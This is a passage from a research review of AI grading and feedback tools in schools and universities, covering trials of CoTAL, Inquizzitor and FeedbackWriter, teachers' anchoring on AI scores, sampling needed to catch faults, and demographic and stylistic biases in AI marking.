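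Across nine kinds of text, the predicted comments scored an average of 2.90 out of 10 for how well they matched the experts' comments without a rubric, 4.66 with the first draft of the rubric and 4.93 with the revised version. Most of the improvement came with the first draft. On the task closest to education, revision did not make the rubric cover more of the reference criteria, and it increased the number of inappropriate criteria. The rubric also didn't help a model improve its drafts on that task. Another language model judged the matches, and the comments were synthetic on seven of the nine tasks, so the method still needs a trial with teachers' own comments.

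RubricWorld and CARO still depend on people to set the standard. Both need an initial rubric and human-scored answers, and they treat the human scores as correct, so the revised rubric will reproduce any misunderstanding the scorers share. If a teacher complains that a "yes" with good reasons should earn more than a bare "no" on Morgan's question, neither system can act on that until someone changes the scores. Complaints about tone don't affect the scores, so neither system would respond to them.

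Automatic revision could also change what students have to do without any teacher deciding on the change. CARO's rule about specific evidence may be sensible, but in practice it makes points harder to earn. A teacher can still read the revised rubrics before the tool uses them. Pu and colleagues also recommend that humans review disputed or consequential scores and that people have a way to contest errors.

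### When teachers and students want different things

No test can settle a disagreement about what feedback should do. CoTAL's students wanted feedback to show them a better answer, while their teachers wanted it to include questions that would make students think. The researchers plan to add model answers, which would suit the students, but students who see the answer alongside the question have little reason to work it out themselves.

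The economics course had the same problem. FeedbackWriter's instructions were to ask guiding questions without revealing the answer, but assistants often added hints when they thought students would be stuck. One told a student that a solution "changes the type of good". Assistants also said that writing a good guiding question was harder than adding detail to one. It therefore makes sense for the AI to draft the question and a person to decide how much help to add.

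When there is no assistant to make that decision, the tool could begin with a question, offer a hint if the next attempt is still wrong, and show a model answer after the student has revised. Or it could show a good answer to a similar question. A student who missed Morgan's unequal rainfall could read an explanation of why it is unfair to compare two paper planes thrown with different force. This would show what a complete answer looks like and leave the student to apply the idea to rainfall. Designers would still need to test whether either approach helps students answer a new question.

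Requests for praise and for short comments also conflict. CoTAL's students and teachers wanted the feedback to mention what a student had got right. Many of the economics assistants cut such remarks, along with explanations of why a missing point mattered, because they thought busy students would skip a long comment. A short phrase naming the correct part might satisfy both sides, whereas a general instruction to be encouraging would probably produce longer comments.

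The right level of strictness depends on who sees the AI's output first. The economics assistants preferred an AI that was too strict, since they could easily dismiss an unfair criticism but might overlook a mistake the AI had missed. This preference makes sense when a person reviews every judgement. If the output goes straight to students, they unfairly lose points and have to complain to get them back. A school that stops reviewing each answer should reconsider the strictness of its prompt, even if the teachers were happy with it before.

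Teachers also disagree with each other, and one solution is to let each choose their own settings, as the Writing Analytics Tool now does for its targets. This works well for the length or style of comments, but for scoring, each teacher's version needs its own test. If ten teachers each use a different rubric for the same question, someone has to run ten tests after every model update, and the teachers may first have to rescore the test answers by their own standards.

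## Do the revisions improve the tool and help students learn?

The Vanderbilt group put its revisions into classrooms in 2025. Cohn and colleagues report that its agent, Inquizzitor, used questions, rubrics and prompts that reflected comments from CoTAL's teachers and students. The revised tool scored well and students liked it. But the study had no comparison group, so we can't tell from it whether the critique improved the tool or whether students learned more. Randomised trials of other tools provide more evidence about learning, and most of them find that AI feedback improves students' current work more than their later work.

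### How well Inquizzitor scored

Students did the Rules, Debugging and Engineering Tasks in an online form, and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored each answer with a CoTAL prompt. In the chat that followed, the agent had the student's answer, the score, the reasons for the score and the rubric, along with six aims for its messages. Three came from learning theory: to pitch help at a level just beyond what the student could do alone, build confidence and suggest next steps. Teachers asked for the other three, which were to write readable messages, keep the conversation on task and keep to its scores when students argued. The 104 sixth-graders completed 282 assessments and had 288 conversations.

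Cohn and colleagues tested the prompt in stages on 50 answers per task to find out what each part contributed. The figures are quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) scores.

| Prompt | Rules | Debugging | Engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, question and rubric only | 0.913 | 0.923 | 0.897 |
| Two scored examples added | 0.936 | 0.945 | 0.807 |
| Reasoning added to the examples | 0.960 | 0.961 | 0.849 |
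| Rubric clarified, corrective example added | not needed | not needed | 0.906 |
| Two human scorers | 0.866 | 0.941 | 0.907 |

GPT-4o did most of this well without any examples. Between the plainest prompt and the finished one, its exact matches with the human score rose from 31 to 36 out of 50 on the Rules Task, from 36 to 39 on the Debugging Task and from 41 to 43 on the Engineering Task. That is ten more matches out of 150, and with so few answers, some of the gain could be luck.

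The Engineering Task, Morgan's question, is the most relevant to the critique loop. Adding two scored examples made the scoring worse, and adding reasoning only partly reversed this. The researchers then looked for recurring errors, clarified the rubric and added one more example, which raised exact matches from 39 to 43. A teacher's complaint might well lead to a similar edit, but here the researchers found the errors themselves.

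The model agreed with the human scores at least about as well as two people agreed with each other. This comparison slightly favors the model, because the two people scored independently, whereas the researchers compared the model with scores that one of them had assigned and another had checked.

### Why the earlier study is a poor baseline

In the CoTAL study, GPT-4 with a plain prompt had a QWK of 0.561 for the total score on the Debugging Task. In 2025, GPT-4o with a plain prompt reached 0.923 on the same task. By then, the group had revised its rubric, questions and prompts, the model was newer, and different students had written the answers. The two figures can't show how much each change contributed.

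Cohn and colleagues report that scoring improved considerably on all the assessments. However, agreement on the whole score, measured by quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), clearly improved only for the Debugging Task.

| Task | CoTAL with GPT-4 | Inquizzitor with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | 0.968 | 0.960 |
| Debugging | 0.779 | 0.961 |
| Engineering | 0.965 | 0.906 |

The fall on Morgan's question doesn't mean that the revisions did harm, because the 2025 answers were harder to score. In the earlier study, 63% of students scored 0, which under the original rubric means they answered "yes", and that is easy to recognise. In 2025 only 12% scored 0, so far more answers called for a judgement about constraints, rainfall and fairness. People found these answers harder to score too, and QWK between the two human scorers fell from 0.975 to 0.907. Fewer students may have scored 0 because the question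 had become clearer, the teaching had improved, or these students were stronger.

The researchers could separate the effect of the rubric from that of the model by having each model score the same answers with the old rubric and the new one. If GPT-4o did better with the new rubric, the improvement would be due to the revision.

### Did the agent do what people had asked for?

CoTAL's teachers asked for next steps, and its students wanted more help improving wrong answers. Inquizzitor's agent was accordingly prompted to suggest steps a student could take, but 51% to 57% of the agent's messages, depending on the task, included no such suggestion.

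This figure comes from another language model, OpenAI's o3, which rated the agent's messages on every aim except readability, which the researchers measured with a formula. Two researchers also rated a sample of 50 messages for each aim that o3 judged. Their ratings agreed closely with o3's, with a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.79 for next steps and between 0.84 and 0.93 for the other aims. The ranges below cover the three tasks. The table leaves out neutral messages, such as one that hinted at a next step without spelling it out.

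| Aim | Messages that met it | Messages that failed it |
|---|---|---|
| Help at the right level (first message only) | 59–66% | 5–30% |
| Building confidence | 39–48% | 7–12% |
| Next steps | 18–29% | 51–57% |
| Readability | 78–89% | 11–22% |
| Staying on task | 19–30% | 4–5% |

A perfect score for next steps would be undesirable because not every message calls for them. For example, one student opened by asking the agent to name a basketball player. But the agent also left out next steps with students who were working seriously. Cohn and colleagues found that it tended to answer a question and stop there. A fairer measure might be the share of conversations that contained at least one specific next step.

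We also don't know whether 18–29% was an improvement, because nobody counted next steps in the explanations that CoTAL's teachers and students had read. The figures do show that adding a request to the prompt isn't enough to fulfil it. Designers who act on a complaint about missing content should count how often that content appears before and after they edit the prompt.

The agent did better at meeting the request for more recognition of what students had got right. Between 39% and 48% of messages contained explicit praise or encouragement, and no more than 12% offered no support. The agent was less reliable at choosing the level of help. On the Rules Task, 30% of its opening messages didn't suit what the student already knew, compared with 5% on the Engineering Task.

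The readability figures are the least informative. They come from the Flesch-Kincaid formula, which estimates the American school grade needed to read a text:

$$\text{grade} = 0.39 \times \frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} + 11.8 \times \frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}} - 15.59$$

The sentence "Set absorption to the absorption limit when rainfall is greater" has 10 words and 17 syllables, so its grade level is 3.9 + 20.06 − 15.59, or about 8.4. The researchers counted anything below 9 as readable, although the students were in sixth grade. But the formula also rates "absorption" as a hard word even for students who have used it for weeks, so the score doesn't show whether a student would understand the sentence.

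All 104 students filled in an anonymous survey. On a five-point scale, their average ratings were 4.03 for enjoyment, 3.82 for helpfulness, 3.90 for accuracy and 3.48 for trust in the agent to evaluate their work. One student called the agent "very accurate but also a bit stubborn". The lower rating for trust makes sense, since a student can enjoy a chat about a score without wanting an AI to decide the grade. These averages can't be compared with the CoTAL focus group's percentages, because the two groups answered different questions about different kinds of tool. The students in the 2025 classes also never saw the old version, so they couldn't say whether the new one was better.

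### A randomised trial with human review

*AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* provides much stronger evidence of an effect on students' work. It reports a trial of FeedbackWriter in an introductory economics course at the University of Michigan, with 354 students and 11 teaching assistants. For the first essay, the researchers randomly assigned some assistants and their sections to use FeedbackWriter. The others used the same interface, rubrics and file of past comments, but without AI suggestions. The groups swapped for the second essay.

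For each line of the rubric, GPT-4o highlights the relevant sentences in the essay and drafts a comment, which appears next to one that instructors have used before. The assistant's comment box starts empty, so students see only what the assistant chooses to enter.

Students then revised their essays. With AI suggestions, the average score rose from 47% on the first draft to 69% on the final one, compared with a rise from 50% to 67% without them. After adjusting for differences between essays, students and assistants, *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* estimates the benefit at about 5 percentage points, or two more rubric lines. The effect size is 0.50 standard deviations, enough to move an average student to about the 70th percentile.

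The scoring may have favoured the AI group. GPT-4o scored the drafts with the same procedure it used to suggest comments, so it first flagged for assistants what was missing and later checked whether students had added it. An expert checked 2,100 of these judgements and found 84.6% of them correct. This supports GPT-4o's general accuracy but doesn't rule out a bias towards essays revised in response to its own suggestions. Having people score a large sample from both groups, without knowing which group each essay came from, would show whether there was such a bias.

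Students in the AI group also got a lot more feedback. On the first draft of the second essay, for example, they received about 15 comments each, compared with 7.5 in the other group. The comments more often told them what to do next (89% against 76%) and more often left them to work out the answer (93% against 82%). The trial can't separate the effect of better comments from the effect of more comments. Assistants took about as long to grade with FeedbackWriter as without it, even though they gave more feedback.

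After the final draft, students could take an optional test on the economics. The AI group averaged 59% and the other group 56%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The analysis adjusted for the quality of the final draft, which makes this result less conclusive. Writing a better draft is one of the main ways better feedback could have helped students learn, so the adjustment removes part of the benefit the researchers were looking for.

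Even so, that part was probably tiny. Among otherwise similar students, those whose final drafts scored 5 points higher did only about 0.45 points better on the test. A trial of this size had little chance of detecting such a small difference. The researchers suggest that a single revision gives students too little practice with each idea.

The trial's main limitation as evidence about the critique loop is that it could not show whether rewriting the rubrics helped students. The instructors had rewritten them for the AI beforehand, but both groups of teaching assistants used the new versions, so any benefit would have reached both groups of students. The trial tested per-answer review with AI help, since an assistant approved every comment and no group received AI comments without review.

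### What remains when the AI feedback stops

In other trials, learners received AI feedback directly and then took tests without it. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* summarises four of these trials, by Meyer et al., Zhou et al., Kinder et al., and Pankiewicz and Baker.

| Trial | Learners | Comparison | While they had AI feedback | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meyer | 459 school students learning English | Instruction to revise | Slightly better revisions | No significant difference on a new essay |
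| Zhou | 257 programming students | Standard error messages | Slightly higher scores, less getting stuck | Almost all benefits disappeared |
| Pankiewicz and Baker | 248 programming students | Standard error messages | More focus, less frustration | Same scores, but finished in 27 minutes instead of 33 |
| Kinder | 269 trainee teachers | Fixed comments by experts | Spent longer on each word of feedback | Slightly better reasoning, no more accurate decisions |

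Zhou's results are the most worrying for schools. Students could see the AI's explanations of their errors during the first half of each module but not the second, when they did about as well as students who had never had the explanations. The explanations apparently helped them finish exercises without teaching them much about fixing errors alone. Kinder's trial found only a small effect, but it is more hopeful because the trainees applied something from the feedback to a new case, and the comparison group had also received good feedback.

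*LLM-Generated Feedback Supports Learning If Learners Choose to Use It* reports on 885 trainee tutors who took up to seven short lessons, in some of which they could ask for AI comments on their answers. After adjusting for keener learners being more likely to ask, the researchers found that the AI feedback significantly raised final test scores in two of the seven lessons, by 0.28 and 0.33 standard deviations.

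AI feedback doesn't always lead to more revision either. In a randomised experiment with 70 graduate students, *Generative AI offers more, but students revise less* compared AI feedback with a teacher's and found that students revised less in response to the AI's, though it offered more. At Michigan, where assistants chose and edited the AI's comments, students revised better. The two studies differ in too many other ways to show whether the assistants made the difference.

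### Does a human reviewer add anything?

To find out, researchers would have to give some students AI feedback that a person has checked and others the same feedback unchecked. The best recent classroom trials leave out the unchecked group, partly for good ethical reasons.

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial by Google's LearnLM team and Eedi, a mathematics platform, with 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five British schools. When students got a question wrong, some received a written hint and others chatted with a human tutor. In some chats, the tutor wrote the messages. In the rest, Google's LearnLM model drafted them and the tutor approved, edited or replaced each one.

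| Students who answered correctly | Written hint | Tutor alone | LearnLM with tutor's review |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same question, second attempt | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Any further question in the unit | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| First question of the next unit | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The last row is the most interesting because students answered that question without help. Those who had the reviewed AI did 5.5 percentage points better than those who had tutors alone (95% interval −1.4 to 12.4). The difference is probably real, but the trial doesn't rule out there being none. The trial could also have underestimated it, since the same tutors worked in both kinds of chat and some said they had learned new questions from the AI.

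The tutors approved 76.4% of the 3,617 drafts with at most two characters changed, and a later review found only five factual errors. Most edits changed the manner of the drafts, with 44% adjusting the pace, often because the model kept asking a student to explain an answer that was already right, and 20% adjusting the tone. The critique loop seems suited to fixing these problems, and a test could then check whether students do as well with fewer people reviewing the drafts.

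The most direct test of adding human reviewers predates today's language models. In *Experimental Evidence on Artificial Intelligence in the Classroom*, Ferman, Lima and Riva (2020) studied two ways for Brazilian teachers to hand over essay marking. One was fully automatic, and the other added human graders for the aspects of writing that the software handled poorly. The experiment included 178 public schools and about 19,000 final-year students, according to *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Learning in Brazil*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials.

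J-PAL's *Artificial intelligence to strengthen high school students’ writing skills* reports that the platform improved students' writing and their scores on the university entrance exam, but that adding the graders didn't improve results any further. This is a reason to doubt that a human check must help students. It doesn't settle the question for current tools, which write much freer comments and make different mistakes. Review may also be worthwhile for individual students, even if it doesn't raise the average.

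Some evidence does suggest that students learn more when teachers are involved. Borchers and colleagues cite a study of second-language writing in which combined feedback from a teacher and AI led to greater gains in coherence and grammar. *Double-Edged Sword or Sharp Tool* (2026) examines 57,954 essays by 10,195 students, whose teachers checked the AI's feedback over two years, and concludes that both the AI and the teachers were critical to the students' progress. However, students also improve through two years of ordinary lessons, so even a dataset this large can't isolate the effect of the teachers' checks as well as randomly assigning some classes to go without them would.

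### The missing comparison

None of these trials compares the same AI tool before and after revisions based on critique. The nearest equivalent is a trial of MathTutor, a middle-school mathematics program that doesn't use a language model. In *Evaluating a Data-Driven Redesign Process for Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, Lyu, Borchers and colleagues (2026) redesigned four of its units using records of how 103 earlier students worked through them. The records showed, for example, that some graph problems required students to estimate a value between two labelled points, while the program treated this as reading off a number, so the researchers added practice in estimating.

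They then had 123 students use both versions for three days each, in random order. Test scores rose from 41% to 63% with the original and from 39% to 59% with the redesign, so the test detected no extra learning from the redesign. Students did spend more time actively working with the redesign, about 39 minutes compared with 32, and practised five more skills.

Lyu and colleagues think the students had too little practice time. They also point out that the test had no questions on estimating between labelled points, so it couldn't have detected any improvement in the skill they had added. A trial of a revised grading tool could easily have the same flaw. If teachers complain that the feedback confuses absorption with the absorption limit, the final test has to include a question whose answer depends on the difference.

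For CoTAL, the experiment would use one fixed version of the model and one question. Within each class, the researchers would randomly assign students to feedback from the old rubric and prompt or from the revised ones. All students would then answer a new question without help, and another a few weeks later. The first might ask whether a comparison of two fertilisers is fair if one plant got more water. The people scoring these answers wouldn't know which feedback each student had received.

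It would have to be a large experiment. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of *d* standard deviations, each group needs roughly

$$n \approx \frac{16}{d^2}$$

students. An effect of 0.5 takes 64 students per group, but an effect of 0.2 takes 400. If the Vanderbilt group had split its 104 students in two, it could have reliably detected only an effect of about 0.55 or more. In Meyer's trial, receiving AI feedback instead of none improved revisions by just 0.19, and the difference between two versions of the same feedback is likely to be smaller still. A test beforehand would reduce the numbers somewhat.

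Comparing the old version with the new one would show whether the revisions worked, but not whether teachers and students had to be involved. Researchers with the same amount of time might have found many of the same faults, as they did with Morgan's question. The experiment therefore needs a third group of students, whose feedback comes from a version revised by researchers who haven't seen the teachers' or students' comments.

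## Which errors do teachers and students fail to catch?

Revisions can fix only the errors that somebody notices. CoTAL's interviews couldn't show whether the two teachers would have noticed a wrong score. Researchers can test this by giving teachers a deliberately wrong score and measuring how far the teachers correct it.

### Harsh scores and lenient scores

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, asked 1,339 schoolteachers in Greece to review a score of 5 out of 10 on one exercise in their own subject. The exercise had five parts, and a list showed which ones the student had got right. About half the teachers saw work with four correct parts, which deserved 8, so the 5 was too harsh. The others saw work with one correct part, which deserved 2, so the 5 was too lenient. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the score came from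 a colleague or from an AI system. The teacher then gave the score they thought fair.

The researchers measured how far each teacher's score was from the correct one, so a teacher who left the 5 unchanged was three points off.

| Planted score | Average gap, "colleague" | Average gap, "AI" | Effect of the AI label, adjusted (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.39 | 1.59 | 0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
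| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.94 | 1.82 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

Teachers corrected a harsh score less when they thought it came from AI than when they thought it came from a colleague. The raw difference is 0.20 points, or 14% of the gap under the colleague label. After adjusting for the teachers' subjects, counties and personal characteristics, Goulas et al. estimate the difference at 0.30 points, or 22%. The direction of the effect is fairly certain, but its size depends a good deal on the adjustment.

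The label made no significant difference for lenient scores, though the interval is wide, so it could still matter there. But when the researchers analysed all the teachers together, the label widened the gap significantly more for harsh scores than for lenient ones.

The AI label accounts for only part of the error. Teachers who thought a colleague had given the harsh score still left almost half of the original three-point error uncorrected, even with the list of right and wrong parts in front of them. Psychologists call this anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has already seen. Some teachers may have had reasons to weight the parts unequally, but the effect of the AI label remained when the researchers moved the "correct" score by a point.

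The effect was clearest among teachers under 51, those with postgraduate degrees, humanities teachers and those who rated themselves as good with technology. In each of the opposite groups it was too small to detect. These comparisons are less certain than the overall result because some of the intervals overlap. Still, a school can't assume that its keenest users of technology will be the best at checking its AI grader. Years of teaching made no significant difference, but in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment on medical decisions in pathology, more experienced participants relied less on the AI. That experiment also found that time pressure made anchoring worse. The Greek teachers had only one exercise to score. A teacher with a hundred answers to check before the next lesson may do worse, although Goulas and colleagues point out that harder, more ambiguous work could also prompt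 teachers to rely more on their own judgement.

Teachers seem to trust a harsh AI more than a harsh colleague largely because they see it as more capable. After giving their own score, they rated whoever had given the 5 on ability, responsibility, fairness, good intentions and how well they understood the reasons for it. In a statistical analysis of the harsh scores, perceived ability accounted for about 73% of the label's effect and perceived responsibility for about 47%. These shares overlap, so they add up to more than 100%. The researchers suggest that teachers take strictness as a sign of competence. Teachers rated a lenient AI lower than a lenient colleague on all five qualities, and the analysis links those low ratings to firmer corrections.

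This explanation has weaker support than the main result. Teachers rated the AI after scoring, so those who had left a low score in place may have rated it as competent to justify their decision. The average ratings also support the explanation only partly, because even when the score was harsh, teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's, though by a smaller margin.

### Errors in plain sight and errors that need searching for

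The teaching assistants who used FeedbackWriter preferred a strict AI, apparently because they could easily correct it when it wrongly marked a criterion as missing but found it harder to notice when it wrongly marked one as met. "If it said it was good when it wasn't, I might skip over something," one of them said, according to *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions*.

This evidence comes from interviews. Nobody counted the errors that the assistants missed, but the trial's figures allow a rough estimate. The assistants reversed 11.3% of the AI's judgements, while an expert who checked a sample of essays disagreed with 15.4%. If the expert was right and the sample was typical, the assistants missed about a quarter of the AI's errors, or more if some of their reversals were mistakes.

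The Greek teachers and the American assistants had different tasks, which explains most of the apparent conflict. The Greek teachers knew which parts were correct, so the experiment tested whether they would act on an error they could already see. The assistants had to find the error in the essay. If the AI wrongly marks a criterion as missing, the assistant needs to find only one sentence that meets it. If the AI wrongly marks it as met, the assistant has to notice what is missing from the relevant sentences the tool highlights. For example, if a student writes "substitutes" instead of "substitutes in consumption", the answer looks right at a glance.

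The raw Greek figures are also closer to the assistants' experience than the headline result suggests. The AI label made teachers worse at correcting harsh scores in particular, but teachers left more of the lenient error in place under both labels, with a larger average gap for lenient scores than for harsh ones. They may have been reluctant to give anyone a 2.

### Twelve graders and 82 answers

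Few teachers will get a list of which parts are right, and most will have to check far more than one piece of work. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave 12 experienced graders a more realistic task. The researchers, from Saarland University and the University of Freiburg, held four workshops, two with computer scientists and two with psychologists. OpenAI's o4-mini had scored 41 answers to each of two exercises, and the graders had 20 minutes to check all 82 scores, or less than 15 seconds for each.

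Most graders started by grading every answer themselves and comparing their score with the AI's, but soon found they couldn't finish. "You still had to read everything, you still had to assess everything," one psychologist complained. Graders described feeling frustrated, stressed, bored or useless. One said the layout of the answers brought back old grading habits, even though the instructions were to oversee the AI.

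Afterwards, the graders proposed checking only some of the answers: those with no points or full points, unusual answers, those from students who had narrowly failed, and those whose scores the AI was least confident about. Two of the groups designed a screen without a button for accepting each score, since such a button encourages people to regrade everything. Some graders also favoured the answers that were easiest or most fun to check, which would make the work more bearable but is a poor way to choose a sample. Faas and colleagues did not measure how many errors anyone found. Their workshops show what graders can tolerate, but whether the proposed checks would catch more errors remains to be tested.

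The graders also disliked taking points away. One focused on answers with full points because that seemed efficient, but felt bad about lowering students' scores. Another grader in the same group looked for points that the AI had wrongly withheld and found this more pleasant. This grader said, "Too many points do not hurt the student." That may be true of an exam, at least for the student who gets the points, but it is mostly false in formative assessment, because a student who gets full points for a misconception has no reason to think about it again.

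### Can students make up for what teachers miss?

If teachers are too willing to accept harsh AI scores, students might correct for this, since they have a reason to object to low scores. Strictness was the most common complaint about the AI grader in Orgill and colleagues' computing course. No study has tested whether students' objections offset teachers' readiness to accept harsh scores, but they probably do so only in part.

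A student's complaint gives the teacher a reason to recheck the score, but the teacher will usually still see the AI's score while doing so. The Greek teachers had clear evidence that the score of 5 was wrong and still didn't fully correct it. A complaint is weaker evidence than the list those teachers had, which is another reason to have someone rescore disputed answers without seeing the AI's score.

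Only some of the students who deserve more points complain. To complain, a student has to believe that their answer was right, and some of the undergraduates in Bo and colleagues' experiment blamed themselves when the chatbot was at fault. Relying on complaints to catch grading errors therefore favours confident students.

Teachers and students are more likely to miss lenient errors than harsh ones. Students rarely complain about points they didn't earn, assistants find it hard to notice when a criterion is wrongly marked "met", and some graders feel bad about taking points away. If a school changes its prompt mainly in response to complaints, the AI grader will probably become more generous over time, and teachers and students will be slow to notice.

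### How many answers someone has to read

Even a perfectly alert reader can't notice a fault that doesn't occur in the sample. If a fault affects a share *p* of answers, the chance that a random sample of *n* answers includes it at least once is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

There were 23 students in CoTAL's focus group, so for any one question they could have seen at most 23 scored answers.

| Share of answers with the fault | Chance of at least one in 23 answers | Answers needed for a 95% chance |
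|---|---|---|
| 20% | 99% | 14 |
| 5% | 69% | 59 |
| 1% | 21% | 299 |

A group that reads 23 answers will almost certainly encounter a fault that affects one answer in five. If the fault affects one in 20, there is nearly a one-in-three chance that nobody in the group will see it. Even if none of the 23 answers contains the fault, it could still affect as many as 12% of all answers, at the usual 95% level of confidence.

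These figures assume that readers recognise the fault every time. If they recognise it only half the time, the chance of catching the 5% fault in 23 answers falls from 69% to 44%, and they would need 119 answers instead of 59 for a 95% chance. Designers may also want to see an error twice before they treat it as a pattern. Even if readers recognise every fault, the chance of finding at least two examples of the 5% fault is only 32% in 23 answers, and a 95% chance requires 93 answers.

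Real samples are also less varied than random ones. All 23 students came from one teacher's class, so they had probably learned similar ways of explaining runoff. If the model misreads a phrase common in another school, this sample would not have revealed it. Checking 59 answers from ten classes is therefore more informative than checking 59 from two.

### Faults that no single class can show

People who judge each comment by itself will miss some faults, even in a large sample. In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) asked four language models for feedback on 600 essays by American eighth-graders. They submitted each essay several times without changing it, but described the student differently in the prompt, for example as Black, White, female or an English language learner.

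Describing the student in the prompt changed the feedback in stereotyped ways. When the prompt called the student an English language learner, the models wrote more about spelling, verb tenses and vocabulary and less about evidence and argument. The 20 words most typical of this feedback made up 4.9% of the relevant words when the prompt gave no description, and 3.8 percentage points more when it did. Students described as Hispanic also got more corrections to their English. Students described as Black got more praise, less criticism and suggestions to write about their own experience. For students described as having a learning disability, the models recommended shorter and simpler sentences.

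A teacher reading one of these comments would see little wrong with it, because capitalising "I" is good advice and most students like to hear that their story is powerful. The problem is which students get which advice, and it shows only when someone compares the feedback that different students receive for the same work. Nobody can do that in an ordinary class, because every student has written something different. Even with identical essays, Tan and colleagues needed about 300 per description before the patterns in the wording became stable, ten times the size of a large class.

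The models in this study were GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and two versions of Llama, all now old. *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics* (Du, Borchers and Cukurova, 2025) tested six models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In one test, the prompt identified the writer as John from an all-boys school, Emily from an all-girls school or Alex from a mixed one. Feedback from three models changed significantly. The change was small for GPT-5 mini and large for Llama 3 8B, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and two DeepSeek models showed none.

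In another test, the prompt didn't mention the writer, but the researchers changed gendered words in the essay, such as "he" to "she". Changing male words to female ones shifted the feedback from all six models, while the reverse had no clear effect. The researchers used different essays for the two directions, which may explain part of the difference. They also measured only how much the meaning of the feedback changed, not whether the feedback got worse. Du and colleagues read examples and found that male cues tended to produce feedback that offered the student choices, while female cues tended to produce instructions.

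Participants at the mathematics educators' summit often asked for AI tools that are relevant to students' cultures. A designer could easily try to meet this request by adding each student's background to the prompt, but those descriptions triggered the stereotyped feedback. It is safer to leave them out unless tests show that they help. In *Marked Pedagogies*, names that suggested a student's race or gender had smaller and less consistent effects than explicit descriptions.

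Leaving out the description may not be enough for students writing in a second language. *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics* (2025) found that GPT-4o could often infer from an essay whether English was the writer's first language. On some sets of essays, its scores for non-native writers were less accurate when it had correctly identified them as non-native.

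Scores can also differ by language background across a whole test. In *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, Gayed (2026) used a version of Google's Gemma 3, trained on human-scored essays, to score 12,100 essays from the TOEFL English test, with 1,100 from speakers of each of 11 languages. Human raters had placed every essay in a low, medium or high band. Within each band, the model gave higher scores to speakers of European languages than to speakers of East Asian languages.

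Part of this difference could reflect the quality of the essays, because the bands are broad. Raters placed 61% of the German speakers' essays in the high band but only 17% of the Japanese speakers' essays, so the German speakers' medium-band essays may also have been better, on average, than the Japanese speakers'. Separating bias from quality would require the raters' exact scores, which the public data don't include. The pattern is visible in 12,100 essays, but a teacher with two Japanese speakers in the class could not have found it.

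In a demonstration in *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), ChatGPT gave a third-grader's essay a lower score when one word in the prompt changed from "White" to "Black". This result is a good reason to run a larger test, but by itself it can't show whether the model treats Black students worse in general or whether its scores for this essay vary from one attempt to the next.

### Style over substance

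AI marking can also be biased by how students write. OpRaise, a research project led from the University of Cambridge, compared AI and human marks on 761 psychology essays from three British universities. Its *AI in University Assessment* covers GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, which were current in April 2026. The models gave higher marks to essays that were longer, had more complex sentences or used a wider range of words. These effects were mostly small, but the same features were almost unrelated to the human marks.

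The models also pulled marks towards the middle. On average, the AI gave several points less to an essay that a human had marked at 75 out of 100, and several points more to one marked at 50. Some of this would happen with a second human marker too, because an unusually high or low mark often includes some luck. But a second human's marks should be about as spread out as the first's, while the AI's marks were only 47% to 82% as spread out, depending on the model and the university. OpRaise tried 27 kinds of prompt for each model, including some that explicitly said to avoid the problem, and it remained even with the best prompts.

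A marker who sees that an AI gave an excellent essay 68 will probably find the mark a little low but reasonable. They would have to compare many marks to notice that excellent essays keep getting 68. In the University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* (2026), project leader Deborah Talmi warns that relying on such models would produce grading that "underestimates brilliance".

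Using several models doesn't solve this. The combined marks of all three models put an essay in the same degree class as the human markers 63% of the time at Cambridge, 53% at Nottingham and 35% at Manchester Metropolitan. The models agreed with each other much more than with people, and at least two of the three chose the same class for over 99% of the essays. A school that checks one model against another may therefore be reassured by agreement between two models that share a fault.

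Long university essays are a harder test than the short answers in CoTAL, where the rubric specifies exactly what earns a point. But a short answer can also be fluent and wrong, so it would be sensible to rewrite some answers in plainer or more elaborate language, without changing the content, and see whether the scores stay the same.

### Better ways to check

A remedy for anchoring is for teachers to score an answer before they see the AI's score. The FeedbackWriter assistants said they already made up their own minds first, yet they still found a false "met" hard to notice. Trying to judge independently may not be enough when the AI's judgement is on the screen, so the software should hide it until the teacher has entered a score. This takes as long as ordinary grading, so it is practical for a sample of answers but not for all of them.

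Nobody has yet shown how much hiding the score would help teachers. In the Greek experiment, every teacher saw a suggested score, so there was no comparison group without one. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2025) registered a trial that would include such a group, *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading*. They planned to recruit about 1,500 teachers and compare grading with no AI score, with an AI score, and with an AI score plus a short explanation. Some of the AI scores would be wrong. The registry lists no results. The group is also developing training for teachers, according to Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*. In that article, Megalokonomou says that warning people that AI can be wrong is not enough, and that they need to see how their own judgement is likely to fail.

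One way for a school to see which errors its teachers miss is to change a few AI scores in a practice set, some up and some down, and check which ones they correct. Planted errors can also help estimate how many real errors remain. Suppose a teacher finds six of ten planted errors and 12 real ones. If planted and real errors are equally hard to spot, the teacher has found about 60% of the real errors, so there were about 20 and about eight remain. With only ten planted errors, this estimate is very rough, since the true catch rate could be anywhere from 26% to 88%. It is also too optimistic if the planted errors are more obvious than the real ones.

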